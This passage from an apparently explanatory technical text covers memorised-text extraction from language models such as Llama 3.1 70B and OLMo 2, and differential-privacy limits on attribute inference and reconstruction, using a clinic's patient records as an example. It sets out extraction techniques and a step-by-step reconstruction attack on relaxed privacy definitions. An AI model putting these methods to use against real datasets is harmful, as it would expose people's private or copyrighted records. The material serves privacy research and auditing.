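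Between 0.16 and 1.44 per cent of the models' output matched their training data. Each model produced between 365,000 and 2.9 million distinct 50-token strings from that data, although strings can overlap, so the number of separate passages is smaller. The total rose with more output. A GPT-Neo model with 6 billion weights produced more than 30 million distinct strings when the researchers generated 500 times as much text. A Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights produced more than GPT-Neo at first but ran out of new strings sooner, so a short test can rank two models in the wrong order.

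### Rates for open-weight models in 2025 and 2026

Anyone who has a model's weights can calculate how likely it is to produce a passage, without generating the passage thousands of times. The calculation multiplies the probabilities of the tokens. If $z$ is a training passage, the attacker supplies its first $a$ tokens, and the target is the next 50, then

$$p_z=\prod_{t=a+1}^{a+50}\Pr(z_t\mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1}).$$

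Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, count a passage as extracted if $p_z$ is at least 0.1 per cent, or one success in a thousand attempts. To reach that threshold, the model must give the correct token an average probability of about 87 per cent over 50 consecutive tokens. They tested 14 models on overlapping passages from 200 books in Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that several of the models' developers had used for training.

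The rate for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on random passages from Books3 was only about 0.6 per cent, but individual books varied greatly. The table shows the percentage of each of two books that lies within passages with $p_z$ of at least 1 per cent.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9 | 0.4 |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5 | 0.3 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4 | 0.3 |

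Llama 3.1 70B generated a nearly exact copy of the whole *Harry Potter* book when prompted with a few opening words. As with attack Y, exposure was low on average but almost total in a few cases.

The rate also depends on what counts as success. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) applied four definitions of success to the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model. An edit here means adding, deleting or replacing one token. The last two figures are lower bounds.

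| Definition of success for the next 50 tokens | Passages extracted |
|---|---|
| Choosing the likeliest token each time gives the exact text | 0.61% |
| Choosing the likeliest token each time comes within five edits | 1.62% |
| The exact text has a probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% |
| All versions within five edits have a combined probability of at least 0.1% | 2.57% |

Passages written after the model's training gave rates close to zero under all four definitions. Larger models reproduced more. The number of extractable passages from *The Great Gatsby* rose from 240 in the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 to 4,324 in the 70-billion version.

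Allowing five edits makes sense for copyright, because a book with a few changed commas is still the same book. It is less suitable for privacy, because five edits could replace the diagnosis in a sentence from Dev's medical notes, and one wrong digit makes a phone number useless. An auditor who wants to know whether a model outputs personal facts has to check those facts separately.

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models memorise between 0.1 and 10 per cent of their training passages. These are averages for particular models, datasets and procedures, so the rate for a new model has to be measured separately.

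### Telling memorisation from prediction

A model can complete a passage it has never seen, just as an attacker can guess a common diagnosis without any model. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measures this by comparing training passages with similar passages that the model can't have memorised. This is like testing an attribute inference attack on people whose records weren't in the training set.

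In one test, OLMo 2 32B received the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and of 5,000 written later. When it had to produce only the next 10 tokens, it succeeded for 7.54 per cent of the training passages and about 1.84 per cent of the later ones. Prediction alone could therefore account for about a quarter of the apparent extraction. When it had to produce the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent, and the one success behind the 0.04 per cent figure was text that was probably in the training data after all.

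They also turn the comparison into a test for single passages. Let $N$ be the number of comparison passages, and score every passage by the probability that the model generates it. For a candidate $s$, compute

$$\hat p(s)=\frac{1+\text{number of comparison passages that score at least as high as } s}{N+1},$$

and claim memorisation only if $\hat p(s)\le\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the false-positive rate the tester will accept. With 5,000 comparison passages and $\alpha$ = 0.1 per cent, no more than four of them may score as high as the candidate. The guarantee depends on how well the comparison passages match the candidates in source, style and length.

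At that setting, the test flagged about 2.7 per cent of the 50-token training passages. Errors add up over a long list, as in membership inference. If only one candidate in a hundred is a training passage, about 22 per cent of those flagged would actually be from the training set.

To measure memorisation of whole books, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared each training book with a later book by the same author. They removed quotations from older works and used the highest score in the later book as the threshold for memorisation. By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* but almost none of *Killer Instinct*. Because each comparison has only one book on each side, it gives no formal error rate.

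The thresholds were between 10<sup>−27</sup> and 10<sup>−21</sup>. Someone making a thousand attempts a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to have a 95 per cent chance of generating a passage with a probability of 10<sup>−21</sup>. Only 12.3 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* would be generated word for word within 100,000 attempts, or 18.7 per cent with up to five edits. The paper therefore counts a passage as extractable only if it passes the comparison and an attacker could generate it within a realistic number of attempts. Much of what a model has memorised is accessible only to someone who already has the text and wants to confirm that it was in the training data.

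### Which records come out

Repetition in the training data is the best-established cause of extractability. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that examples are more likely to be extractable the more often they occur. Cooper and Lemley's tests on books included Phi 4, which its developer had not trained on whole copyrighted books. The only passages it reproduced from *We Were Eight Years in Power* were widely copied quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible.

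However, text doesn't have to be widespread to be extracted. The personal details that GPT-2 produced came from a single document, as did several long random identifiers. This is less unusual than it sounds, because Carlini and colleagues count documents, and a string may occur many times in one document. Even so, a clinic can't protect Dev just by deleting duplicate files.

Unusual text may also be at higher risk. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that, among similar languages, models tend to memorise more of those with less training text. This fits the pattern for rare records in tables. But attacks that rank outputs against a second model discard predictable text, so what they find is also skewed towards unusual text. Their results alone can't show how much more often models memorise rare records.

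There is less evidence about text from late in training. Such text is presumably more exposed, because fewer later updates could have overwritten it. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) shows that open-weight models repeat many of the examples that developers use, usually near the end of training, to teach a model how to respond to users. This confirms that late data can be extracted, but it doesn't show that early data is safer. Some developers now also include such examples earlier in training.

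### Why the attacker cannot choose the records

An attacker who infers attributes can target Dev and get at least a weakly informative answer, whereas extraction yields Dev's record only if training happened to make it recoverable. If 1 per cent of the notes on the clinic's 1,000 patients are extractable, about ten patients are exposed, and the attacker can't know beforehand whether Dev is one of them. A failed attempt doesn't show that Dev's notes were absent from the training data.

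The attacker can steer a language model by supplying the text that comes just before the part they want. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) studies attacks that do this, then use membership tests to rank the continuations. When Cooper and Lemley's group supplied 800 tokens instead of 50, the share of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* that they could extract from Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5 to nearly 80 per cent. Even with 800 tokens, the group could not extract parts of several books. The supplied text serves the same purpose as known attributes, and the attacker needs some of it for every target.

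The malicious server in federated learning comes closest to choosing a victim, since it can isolate the age band that contains Dev. But it succeeds only if Dev's record is in the batch and no one else in the batch is in that age band. An attacker who works from a finished classifier's weights can't choose whose records to recover, and gets only records on the classifier's margin, if any.

The table compares these attacks with attribute inference and with joint reconstruction, in which the attacker solves for many records together using published counts or the structure of a random forest.

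| | Attribute inference | Joint reconstruction | Extraction of whole records |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prior knowledge** | Most of each target's record | The counts or the model's structure, and often some columns or the possible values of each field | Little about any individual, but general facts such as the range of pixel values, or some related text |
| **Who selects the records** | The attacker | Nobody, because the attacker solves for the whole table, though they may rank the results afterwards | Mainly the training process, or the make-up of the batch if the attacker uses gradients |
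| **What the attacker recovers** | One hidden value per person | A hidden column or a whole table | Images, rows or passages of text |
| **How to verify success** | Researchers compare guesses with true values, while an attacker relies on confidence scores or patterns within groups | An attacker can check the fit to the release and sometimes prove that only one solution exists | Researchers search the training data, while an attacker relies on the fit to the weights or gradients, or on comparison with text the model never saw |
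| **Usual measure** | Accuracy, or precision and recall, compared with imputation | Share of cells or records correct, compared with guessing | Share of training passages extracted, number of distinct passages, or similarity to the nearest training image |

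## What a per-record privacy guarantee means for many records

When an attack on a model fails, someone may still find a better one. Differential privacy sets a limit that holds for every possible attack, but its definition compares only tables that differ in one record. How well it protects 1,000 patients depends largely on whether their hidden values are related.

### One hidden bit

Suppose an attacker knows everything in the clinic's table except one patient's diabetes entry, $b$, and thinks "yes" (1) and "no" (0) equally likely. The clinic's training procedure satisfies ε-differential privacy for changes to one record's values. Write $P(y\mid b)$ for the probability that the clinic releases output $y$ when the entry is $b$. By Bayes' rule,

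$$\Pr[b=1\mid y]=\frac{\tfrac12P(y\mid 1)}{\tfrac12P(y\mid 1)+\tfrac12P(y\mid 0)}=\frac{1}{1+P(y\mid 0)/P(y\mid 1)}\le\frac{1}{1+e^{-\varepsilon}}=\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

The inequality holds because the guarantee keeps the ratio $P(y\mid 0)/P(y\mid 1)$ at or above $e^{-\varepsilon}$. The same argument works for $b=0$. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the attacker is therefore right with probability at most 0.73, for any output and any attack.

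If the attacker starts with a probability $p$ for "yes" instead of one half, their confidence can rise to at most $pe^{\varepsilon}/(pe^{\varepsilon}+1-p)$. When one patient in ten has diabetes, a release with ε = 1 can raise the attacker's confidence that a particular patient has it from 10 per cent to at most 23 per cent.

These figures use the ε for changing a value, which can be twice the ε for adding or removing a record. Many libraries, including the widely used Opacus, report the add-or-remove ε. If that ε is 1, the ceiling can be as high as 88 per cent instead of 73. Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Membership*, tested whether the difference matters in practice. They repeatedly fine-tuned the last layer of an image classifier, half the time with a target record in the data and half the time with a substitute, and measured how well an attacker could tell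 the two apart. The attacker did better than the add-or-remove ε allows, but stayed within the limit set by the ε for substitution.

The gap was less evident in networks trained from scratch, where the attacker exceeded the add-or-remove limit only by inserting artificial gradients, not ordinary records. Doubling ε is also cautious, and Pradhan and colleagues recommend calculating the substitution figure directly, which usually gives a lower number. *Learning Privately from Graphs* (2026) adopts the substitution convention because of their results.

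### A thousand independent bits

Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, extend the limit to many hidden bits. Their theorem requires each bit to be an independent, fair coin flip, and the release to satisfy ε-differential privacy for flipping any one of them. If $W$ is the number of correct guesses out of $r$, then for every $v$

$$\Pr[W\ge v]\le\Pr\!\left[\mathrm{Binomial}\!\left(r,\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}\right)\ge v\right].$$

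The attacker does no better than someone who tosses a biased coin for each person and is right whenever it lands heads.

The proof goes through the patients one at a time. For any fixed output, the attacker guesses Ana's value correctly with probability at most 0.73 at ε = 1. The attacker is then told Ana's true value. Because the values are independent, knowing Ana's would leave Ben's at even odds without the release. The privacy guarantee holds whatever Ana's value is, so the same calculation gives at most 0.73 for Ben. Repeating this for every patient gives the binomial limit.

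The table shows the limit for attackers who guess for all 1,000 patients and for attackers who must be right about all ten named patients.

| ε | Chance of a correct guess, at most | Correct guesses out of 1,000, on average | Chance of being right about all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (coin flips) | 50% | 500 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 525 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 731 | 4.4% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 953 | 62% |
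| 5 | 99.3% | 993 | 94% |
| 10 | 99.995% | almost 1,000 | 99.95% |

The limit can't be lowered without further assumptions, because a simple procedure called randomised response reaches it. The clinic publishes each patient's true value with probability 0.731 and the opposite value otherwise. This satisfies the guarantee at ε = 1, and an attacker who takes every published value as true is correct about 731 times in 1,000.

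An attacker can't get round the limit by choosing which patients to guess about. The proof fixes the released output first, so it covers an attacker who studies that output and then picks the 50 most promising patients. At ε = 1, the probability of being right about at least 49 of them, as in attack Y, is at most about 3 in a million. At the same ε, if one patient in ten has diabetes and the values are independent, a list of supposed diabetics can't have an expected precision above 23 per cent.

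Most private training of neural networks satisfies a looser guarantee, which adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the definition. A procedure could satisfy it by publishing each patient's diagnosis with probability δ. With δ = 0.00001, each patient's risk would be small, but about ten people in a table of a million would have their diagnoses published. Steinke and colleagues account for this with an extra term that grows with the number of hidden bits. For 1,000 bits and this δ, the limit on attack Y's success rises from 3 in a million to about 1 in 1,000.

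The theorem's original purpose was auditing. An auditor flips a coin for each of many test records to decide whether to include it, trains the model once and guesses which records were included. The bits here record membership, so ε follows the add-or-remove convention. If 800 of 1,000 guesses are right, ε is at least about 1.25, with 95 per cent confidence. Earlier audits typically needed hundreds of training runs. Steinke and colleagues used access to every step of training to show that ε was at least 1.8 for an image classifier with a proven ε of at most 4.

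*Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes a variant in which the auditor guesses which of several candidate records the developer used. This task is closer to inferring an attribute with several possible values.

### Ten relatives with one gene

Independence fails if patients are related. Suppose ten relatives are in the clinic's table, and the attacker knows that either all of them carry a certain gene variant or none do. Changing the answer now means changing ten records. To get from one table to the other, change the relatives' entries one by one. Each change can multiply the probability of an output by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so ten changes can multiply it by at most $e^{10\varepsilon}$. In general, for tables $D$ and $D'$ that differ in $k$ records,

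$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{k\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

If a mechanism is ε-differentially private for one record, it is kε-differentially private for any group of k records, however they are related. This property is called group privacy. Suppose a clinic's dataset contains the records of ten family members, all with the same value for one bit, and an attacker initially considers both values equally likely. At ε = 1, the guarantee limits the attacker's chance of guessing the bit correctly to $e^{10}/(1+e^{10})$, or 99.995 per cent, which is almost no protection. To keep the limit at 73 per cent, as it would be for a single record at ε = 1, the clinic would need ε = 0.1.

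An actual release can come close to this limit. Suppose the clinic publishes the number of carriers among the ten relatives, adding noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1, the standard way to protect a count at ε = 1. The true count is 0 or 10, and the noise rarely exceeds 5. An attacker who guesses 10 when the published number is above 5, and 0 otherwise, is right 99.7 per cent of the time.

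The allowance δ grows faster than ε as the number of records increases. For ten records at a per-record ε of 1, δ increases about 12,800-fold, so a δ of 0.00001 becomes 0.13.

The same problem affects one person with several records. If the clinic stores each visit as a separate row, a patient with ten visits has a guarantee of 10ε, not ε. Kulynych and colleagues note that developers of language models often can't find every document that mentions a person, so they may have to protect single documents instead of people.

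For a whole table of 1,000 related records, group privacy at ε = 1 allows a factor of $e^{1000}$, which is too large to rule anything out. Kulynych and colleagues used group privacy to derive a limit for Narcissus resiliency, a definition that compares an attacker's output with a fresh dataset. They acknowledge that this limit quickly becomes useless as the dataset grows.

### Limits on recovering one record

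Other results concern attackers who want more than one bit about a single person. Let $\kappa$ be the chance that the best blind guess counts as a successful reconstruction. If the clinic had left out the target's record, the model would reveal nothing specific to it, and the attacker would succeed with probability at most $\kappa$. Including the record can multiply that probability by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so

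$$\Pr[\text{successful reconstruction}]\le e^{\varepsilon}\kappa.$$

Balle and colleagues use bounds of this kind to prove reconstruction robustness. For a random four-digit PIN, $\kappa$, the chance of guessing it without access to the model, is 1 in 10,000. The attacker's chance of recovering the PIN is at most 0.03 per cent at ε = 1 and 1.5 per cent at ε = 5. The bound stops being useful just above ε = 9.2, where it reaches 100 per cent.

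They also give a version for Rényi differential privacy, which limits an average of the ratio between the two probabilities rather than its largest value. For a guarantee of order $t$, the ceiling is $(\kappa e^{\varepsilon})^{(t-1)/t}$. With $t = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the attacker's chance of recovering the PIN is at most 1.6 per cent.

Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi (2023), in *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, measure how much information the model carries about the hidden value. Their attacker knows everything except one attribute of one record, which has $M$ possible values. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, relates the chance of guessing a value correctly to the information available about it. When all the values are equally likely, it gives

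$$\Pr[\text{correct guess}]\le\frac{I+\ln 2}{\ln M},$$

where $I$ is the information that the model reveals. Rényi differential privacy of order 1 guarantees that $I\le\varepsilon$. For a random ten-digit number, $\ln M$ is about 23, so at ε = 1 the attacker succeeds at most 7 per cent of the time.

Longer secrets can therefore tolerate a larger ε, roughly in proportion to $\ln M$. Guo and colleagues illustrate this by equating the attacker's advantage in membership inference at ε = 1 with the advantage in inferring a ten-digit number at ε = 23. But in both cases the basic bound allows the attacker to be right every time, so the comparison doesn't show that ε = 23 is safe.

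Their method is more informative when they can calculate $I$ directly for a particular model. They applied it to a warfarin model and the VKORC1 gene, whose most common variant occurred in 37 per cent of patients. With a moderate amount of noise, the bound limited an attacker to being right about 43 per cent of the time. The corresponding ε of about 2 would by itself give a limit of about 81 per cent, ignoring δ. The noise increased the model's prediction error only moderately, but they did not simulate patients' outcomes. Fredrikson and colleagues did so and found that noise could cause deaths.

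Kulynych and colleagues derive one formula for attribute inference, reconstruction and re-identification. It uses the trade-off curve $f$. For each false-positive rate $\alpha$, $f(\alpha)$ is the smallest share of members that any membership test could miss. The bound is

$$\Pr[\text{success}]\le 1-f(\kappa).$$

If an attacker would succeed one time in 10,000 without the release, their success rate with it can therefore be no higher than the share of members that the best membership test detects at a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000. At ε = 1, this limit is again 0.03 per cent. For a yes/no value that is equally likely to be either, the limit is 82 per cent. This is looser than necessary, and a version of the limit specific to yes/no values gives the 73 per cent derived above.

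The trade-off curve describes a procedure in more detail than a single ε does. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (2023) finds that two training algorithms with the same ε can differ in how well they resist reconstruction. For the state-level tables of the 2020 US census, ε is 10.6 with a tiny δ. The usual conversion from ε limits an attacker's gain over blind guessing only to something above 99 percentage points. The Rényi method lowers that limit to 73 points, and the trade-off curve lowers it to 52. A tighter bound also lets developers add less noise for the same proven protection. When Kulynych and colleagues capped the attacker's gain at 15 points, using the tighter bound raised the accuracy of a language model that classified film reviews from 52 to 70 per cent.

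A small gain over guessing is less reassuring when the trait is rare. For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, Kulynych and colleagues report a gain of less than 0.001 percentage points on the census tables. But anyone who answers "no" for everybody is right 99.99 per cent of the time, so no attack could gain more than 0.01 points. An attacker who wants a list of people with the disease cares about the precision of the "yes" answers, which the gain in accuracy doesn't measure.

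Only some of these results cover several unknown records:

| Result | What the attacker doesn't know | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Balle and colleagues | One record | The chance of recovering it |
| Guo and colleagues | One attribute of one record | The chance of guessing it |
| Kulynych and colleagues, main bound | One record | The chance of recovering it or any of its attributes |
| Kulynych and colleagues, average bound | A whole table of independent records | The attack's average success on the table |
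| Steinke and colleagues | Many independent yes/no values | The number of correct guesses |
| Group privacy | Any $k$ records, related or not | The probability of any outcome, but at $k\varepsilon$ |

The average bound in the fourth row compares training records with outsiders, as Golob and colleagues did in their tests. At ε = 1, an attack that succeeds on 1 per cent of outsiders can succeed on at most 2.7 per cent of training records on average. The bounds by Swanberg and colleagues and by Steinke and colleagues both limit the number of correct guesses and require independent values.

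### Does protecting each record protect them all?

Balle and colleagues argue that a defence against an informed adversary, who knows every record except the target, also stops attackers who know less. Stopping attacks on single records stops attacks on many, but only if several conditions hold.

The defence must work against the informed adversary as well as an outsider. Suppose a published count shows that exactly one of Carla and Dev has diabetes. Anyone who knows Carla's diagnosis can then work out Dev's, so the release can't satisfy differential privacy. But an outsider who thought each of them had a 50% chance of having diabetes would still think so after seeing the count, and an audit that scored outsiders' guesses about one patient at a time would find no leak. The step from Ana to Ben in the proof relies on differential privacy excluding such releases.

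A small ε is also necessary, and how small depends on what the attacker wants. If 64 random bits of a record are unknown, the chance of recovering all of them at ε = 10 is at most about 1 in 800 trillion. But the same ε barely limits an attacker who wants one bit from each of 1,000 patients, as the table of correct guesses shows. A developer who chooses ε to prevent attackers from reconstructing whole photographs or documents may therefore leave short fields such as diagnoses exposed. A weak limit doesn't prove that an attack exists. However, solvers did recover about 93 per cent of the cells in one private forest's training table at ε = 5, although some were probably easy to guess.

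Finally, the hidden values must be independent given what the attacker already knows. They aren't independent whenever the release reveals a pattern the attacker didn't know, even if none of the patients are related. Suppose a new condition affects either 90 per cent of patients like Ana or only 10 per cent, and the attacker thinks the two rates equally likely, so the odds for any one patient are even. The clinic then publishes a noisy count of close to 900 for 1,000 such patients, with ε = 1. The attacker answers "yes" for all of them and is right about 900 times, well above the 731 in the table.

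The clinic has kept its guarantee, which doesn't cover patterns across patients. The theorem doesn't apply because each patient's value is evidence about the rate, and so about every other patient. The binomial limit applies only to what a release adds for an attacker who already knows the patterns. An attacker who learns the patterns from the release can exceed that limit even though the guarantee still holds.

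### Guarantees that protect only the real table

Differential privacy must hold for every pair of tables that differ in one record, including tables nobody will ever collect. Some researchers have proposed methods, such as individual differential privacy, that protect only the real table and its immediate neighbours, which requires much less noise. *Reconstruction Attacks on Aggressive Relaxations of Differential Privacy* (Protivash, Durrell and colleagues, 2022) reports that a group of economists and statisticians who called on the US Census Bureau to stop using differential privacy said such methods "may be sensible".

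Under this weaker definition, the data holder can set the noise based on how much changing one record in the real table would change the answer. Protivash and colleagues exploit this with questions of the form "Do more than $b$ people have the trait?", answered with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the true count is far from $b$, changing one record can't alter the answer, so the data holder adds no noise. If the count is $b$ or $b+1$, changing one record can alter the answer, so the data holder adds noise.

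Suppose 41 people have the sickle cell trait. The attacker asks about four thresholds.

| Threshold $b$ | Can one record change the answer? | Published answer |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | No | Exactly 1 |
| 40 | Yes | 1 plus noise |
| 41 | Yes | 0 plus noise |
| 42 | No | Exactly 0 |

Only a count of 41 produces noise at both 40 and 41. This way, the attacker can find exact counts for any range of values, use them to fill in a column, and continue until the whole table is complete. Lowering ε doesn't help, because larger noise is even easier to recognise. The attacker can therefore recover everything with as small a total ε as they like. Protivash and colleagues show that the attack also works if the data holder always adds some noise, because the amount still depends on the real table. The attacker needs far fewer questions to learn one person's attribute.

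The definition fails because it compares the real table with its neighbours as though they would all get the same amount of noise. If the true count had been 42, the data holder would have added no noise at threshold 40, so the attacker can distinguish 41 from 42 immediately.

A stronger version protects every table that differs from the real one in up to $k$ records, but the attack still works on any table with at least $2k$ records. Another relaxation, bootstrap differential privacy, lets an attacker recover every distinct record, though not how often each occurs. Neither definition supports the step-by-step argument behind group privacy, because that argument needs protection between every pair of neighbouring tables along the way, not only those close to the real one.
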